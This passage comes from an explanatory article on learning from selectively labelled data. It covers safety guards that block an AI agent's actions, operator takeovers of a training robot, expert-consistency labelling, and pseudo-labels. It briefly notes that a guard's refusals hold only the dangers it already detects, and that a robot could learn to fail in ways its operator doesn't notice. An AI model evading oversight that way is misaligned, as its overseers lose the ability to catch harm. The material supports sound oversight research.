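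For a software agent, the formula implies that labelling the guard's refusals is the fastest way to collect harmful examples. Suppose an expert needs two minutes to judge a command and the operator wants 120 harmful examples. In the running example, about two in three blocked actions are harmful, so finding enough takes about six hours. It would take 40 hours among all proposed actions and 346 hours among the actions that ran. But the refusals contain only dangers that the guard already detects, so a new guard trained on them alone could not learn about the dangers the old one misses.

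Saunders and colleagues suggest several ways to save time. An agent could seek out catastrophes early in training, while a person or another guard blocks them, or it could first learn to seek them out in simulation. The person could also take breaks when the agent is far from any danger, but a program would then have to decide when to call the person back, and failing to call even once could allow a catastrophe.

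### Learning to predict when a person will step in

In *How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?* (September 2026), Yin, Zhang and colleagues trained a robot arm with a multi-fingered hand to handle objects. An operator could press a pedal to take control and release it once the problem was over. Earlier systems had used such takeovers mainly as examples of correct behaviour. Yin and colleagues also used them to train a world model to predict how likely the operator was to be in control at the next step, and they penalised the robot for actions that made a takeover likely.

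They compared four versions of the robot, each adding something to the one before. The table shows successful attempts at five tasks after training, with the pedal switched off.

| Task | Imitation only | With trial and error | With takeovers | With world model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up a cube | 20 of 30 | 25 of 30 | 25 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Pick up a LEGO object | 19 of 30 | 24 of 30 | 23 of 30 | 29 of 30 |
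| Pick up and place | 13 of 30 | 19 of 30 | 18 of 30 | 27 of 30 |
| Open a drawer | 11 of 20 | 14 of 20 | 15 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| Open, fill and close a drawer | 7 of 20 | 13 of 20 | 12 of 20 | 17 of 20 |

Human takeovers alone did not improve the results. The robot succeeded in 93 of 130 attempts, compared with 95 for ordinary trial and error. Adding the world model raised the total to 122, and the robot also needed less help during training. Of the five tasks, drawer opening had the largest reduction, 84 percent. Late in training, a person controlled 1.8 percent of the steps in that task with the world model and 11.3 percent without it.

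The world model also predicted movement, reward and the end of an attempt, so the gain may not have come from predicting takeovers. Yin and colleagues checked this on two tasks by removing only the takeover penalty. The robot then took longer to reach the point where it needed almost no help, which suggests that predicting takeovers contributed to the gain. But they trained each version only once per task, so the differences could be partly due to chance. The same operator supervised all the training and knew which version was running.

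An intervention is an early sign of danger because a competent operator acts before the harm occurs. The log then contains a warning where it would otherwise show only a safe ending. In this study, the operator was to take over only if the robot was about to leave its permitted space, had dropped the object, or had visibly lost its grip.

The warning is biased because it reflects when the operator expected a failure. Suppose a cautious operator takes over in 20 of 100 grasps. Eight of those 20 would have ended in a drop, and two of the other 80 do. The true rate of drops without help is 10 percent, but a model trained to predict takeovers will estimate the risk at 20 percent. A more relaxed operator might take over in only six grasps, five of which would have failed, and the model would then estimate 6 percent. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that their model reflects the operator's habits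 and may need recalibration for an operator who is more or less cautious.

For this reason, they used the takeover prediction only to choose actions and kept it out of the robot's reward. Adding it to the reward would have changed the estimated value of every step that led to a takeover, even harmless approaches to an object. The final tests counted drops and timeouts as failures whether or not an operator would have stepped in. Otherwise, a robot that had learned to fail in ways the operator didn't notice would have looked safe.

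### Cases on which experts agree

Past decisions can also provide labels at no extra cost, if there is a way to tell which ones to trust. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* proposed treating experts' decisions as correct in cases where the experts almost always decide the same way. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues, 2021) developed this idea for records in which only one expert judged each case.

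They first train a model to predict the experts' decisions and select cases where its predictions have at least 95 percent confidence. High confidence doesn't prove that the experts agree, because one person on the night shift may have handled all the calls of a certain kind. They therefore estimate how each prediction would change if one expert's decisions counted slightly more, and they don't count a case as agreement if the prediction depends mainly on one or a few people. The final model learns from the experts' decisions where they agree and from recorded outcomes everywhere else.

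De-Arteaga and colleagues tested the method with real emergency-room data and 20 simulated experts, who decided which patients needed priority. The recorded outcome was hospital admission, which missed some patients in need. The table shows how often each model ranks a patient who needed priority above one who did not. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Simulated experts | Outcomes only | Decisions only | Combined |
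|---|---|---|---|
| Often misjudge one type of patient, otherwise accurate | 0.796 | 0.432 | 0.860 |
| Half of them reject every woman | 0.795 | 0.669 | 0.816 |
| All reject 80% of women who need priority | 0.795 | 0.612 | 0.807 |
| All reject every woman | 0.795 | 0.544 | 0.602 |

The method can learn something useful from experts even when a model trained only on their decisions would be poor. It also withstands some bias that the experts share. If they reject 80 percent of the women who need priority, their decisions about these women are not predictable enough to count as agreement. But if they all reject every woman, the method treats this as certain knowledge, and the combined model does much worse than one that doesn't use their decisions.

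The records alone can't show whether agreement comes from expertise or prejudice. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest checking whether the experts' labels sharply change how often the model selects members of each group. In the simulations, the difference in selection rates between women and men shifted by 0.59 when every expert rejected every woman, and by 0.10 to 0.21 in the other biased scenarios. A large shift is a warning sign but doesn't prove prejudice, because the groups may have different needs. Agreement among software guards is weak evidence if they are all versions of the same AI model.

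The main test on real decisions used 46,544 calls to the child-protection hotline in Allegheny County. The recorded outcome was whether a child was living outside the home within two years. This is an imperfect measure of danger, because social workers can often help a child at risk without separating the family. The researchers therefore kept back two other results for testing: whether the visiting social worker found the report justified and whether the family was offered services.

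A model trained only on removals gave too little priority to calls that led to these other results. The combined model identified such calls considerably more accurately and predicted removals about as well. This supports the view that staff had recognised risks that the recorded outcome missed. However, a social worker's finding that a report is justified is itself an opinion, and may reflect beliefs that hotline staff share.

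All three results were also available only for calls that the staff chose to investigate. The test therefore shows that experts' decisions improved the ranking of investigated calls, but it doesn't show that the staff were right about the calls they consistently dismissed. An operator who labels blocked actions by agreement among guards would also have no outcomes to check those labels against.

### Filling the gaps with the model's own estimates

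A model can also label the cases with missing outcomes itself, which avoids the cost of experts. These pseudo-labels come from the same data as the original estimate, so they are not outside labels, but they can help a model use the recorded features of those cases.

In the running example, an agent that ignores those features would give each of the 135 blocked actions a 1.16 percent chance of harm, so its overall estimate would stay at 1.16 percent. In the earlier version where the guard randomly blocks nine in ten of the 150 production commands, a model that estimates harm separately for these commands would give each blocked one a two in three chance of harm. This adds 90 expected harms and brings the overall estimate to the correct 10 percent. So pseudo-labels work here under the same conditions as weighting the executed actions.

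Chang and Wiens use a more elaborate version for hospital records. They train a model on the patients who received a test, use its estimates as provisional labels for everyone else, and retrain it, repeating the last two steps until the estimates settle. Their method also estimates each patient's chance of receiving a test. To offset differences in how often doctors test different groups, it lowers an untested patient's estimated risk more if that patient was likely to be tested.

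In one set of simulations, doctors tested a quarter of the patients and tested one group twice as often as the other. The method's median ranking score, on the same scale as the table above, was 0.787, compared with 0.815 for a model trained only on tested patients. But the method's worst score was higher, at 0.768 compared with 0.623, and its accuracy differed less between the two groups.

The method did better on records of 5,301 hospital patients, where the task was to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Its median score was 0.620, compared with 0.593 for the next best method and 0.633 for a model given every result. About 90 percent of these patients had received a test, and the researchers hid many of the results to imitate selective testing. They needed the real results to measure how accurate the pseudo-labels were.
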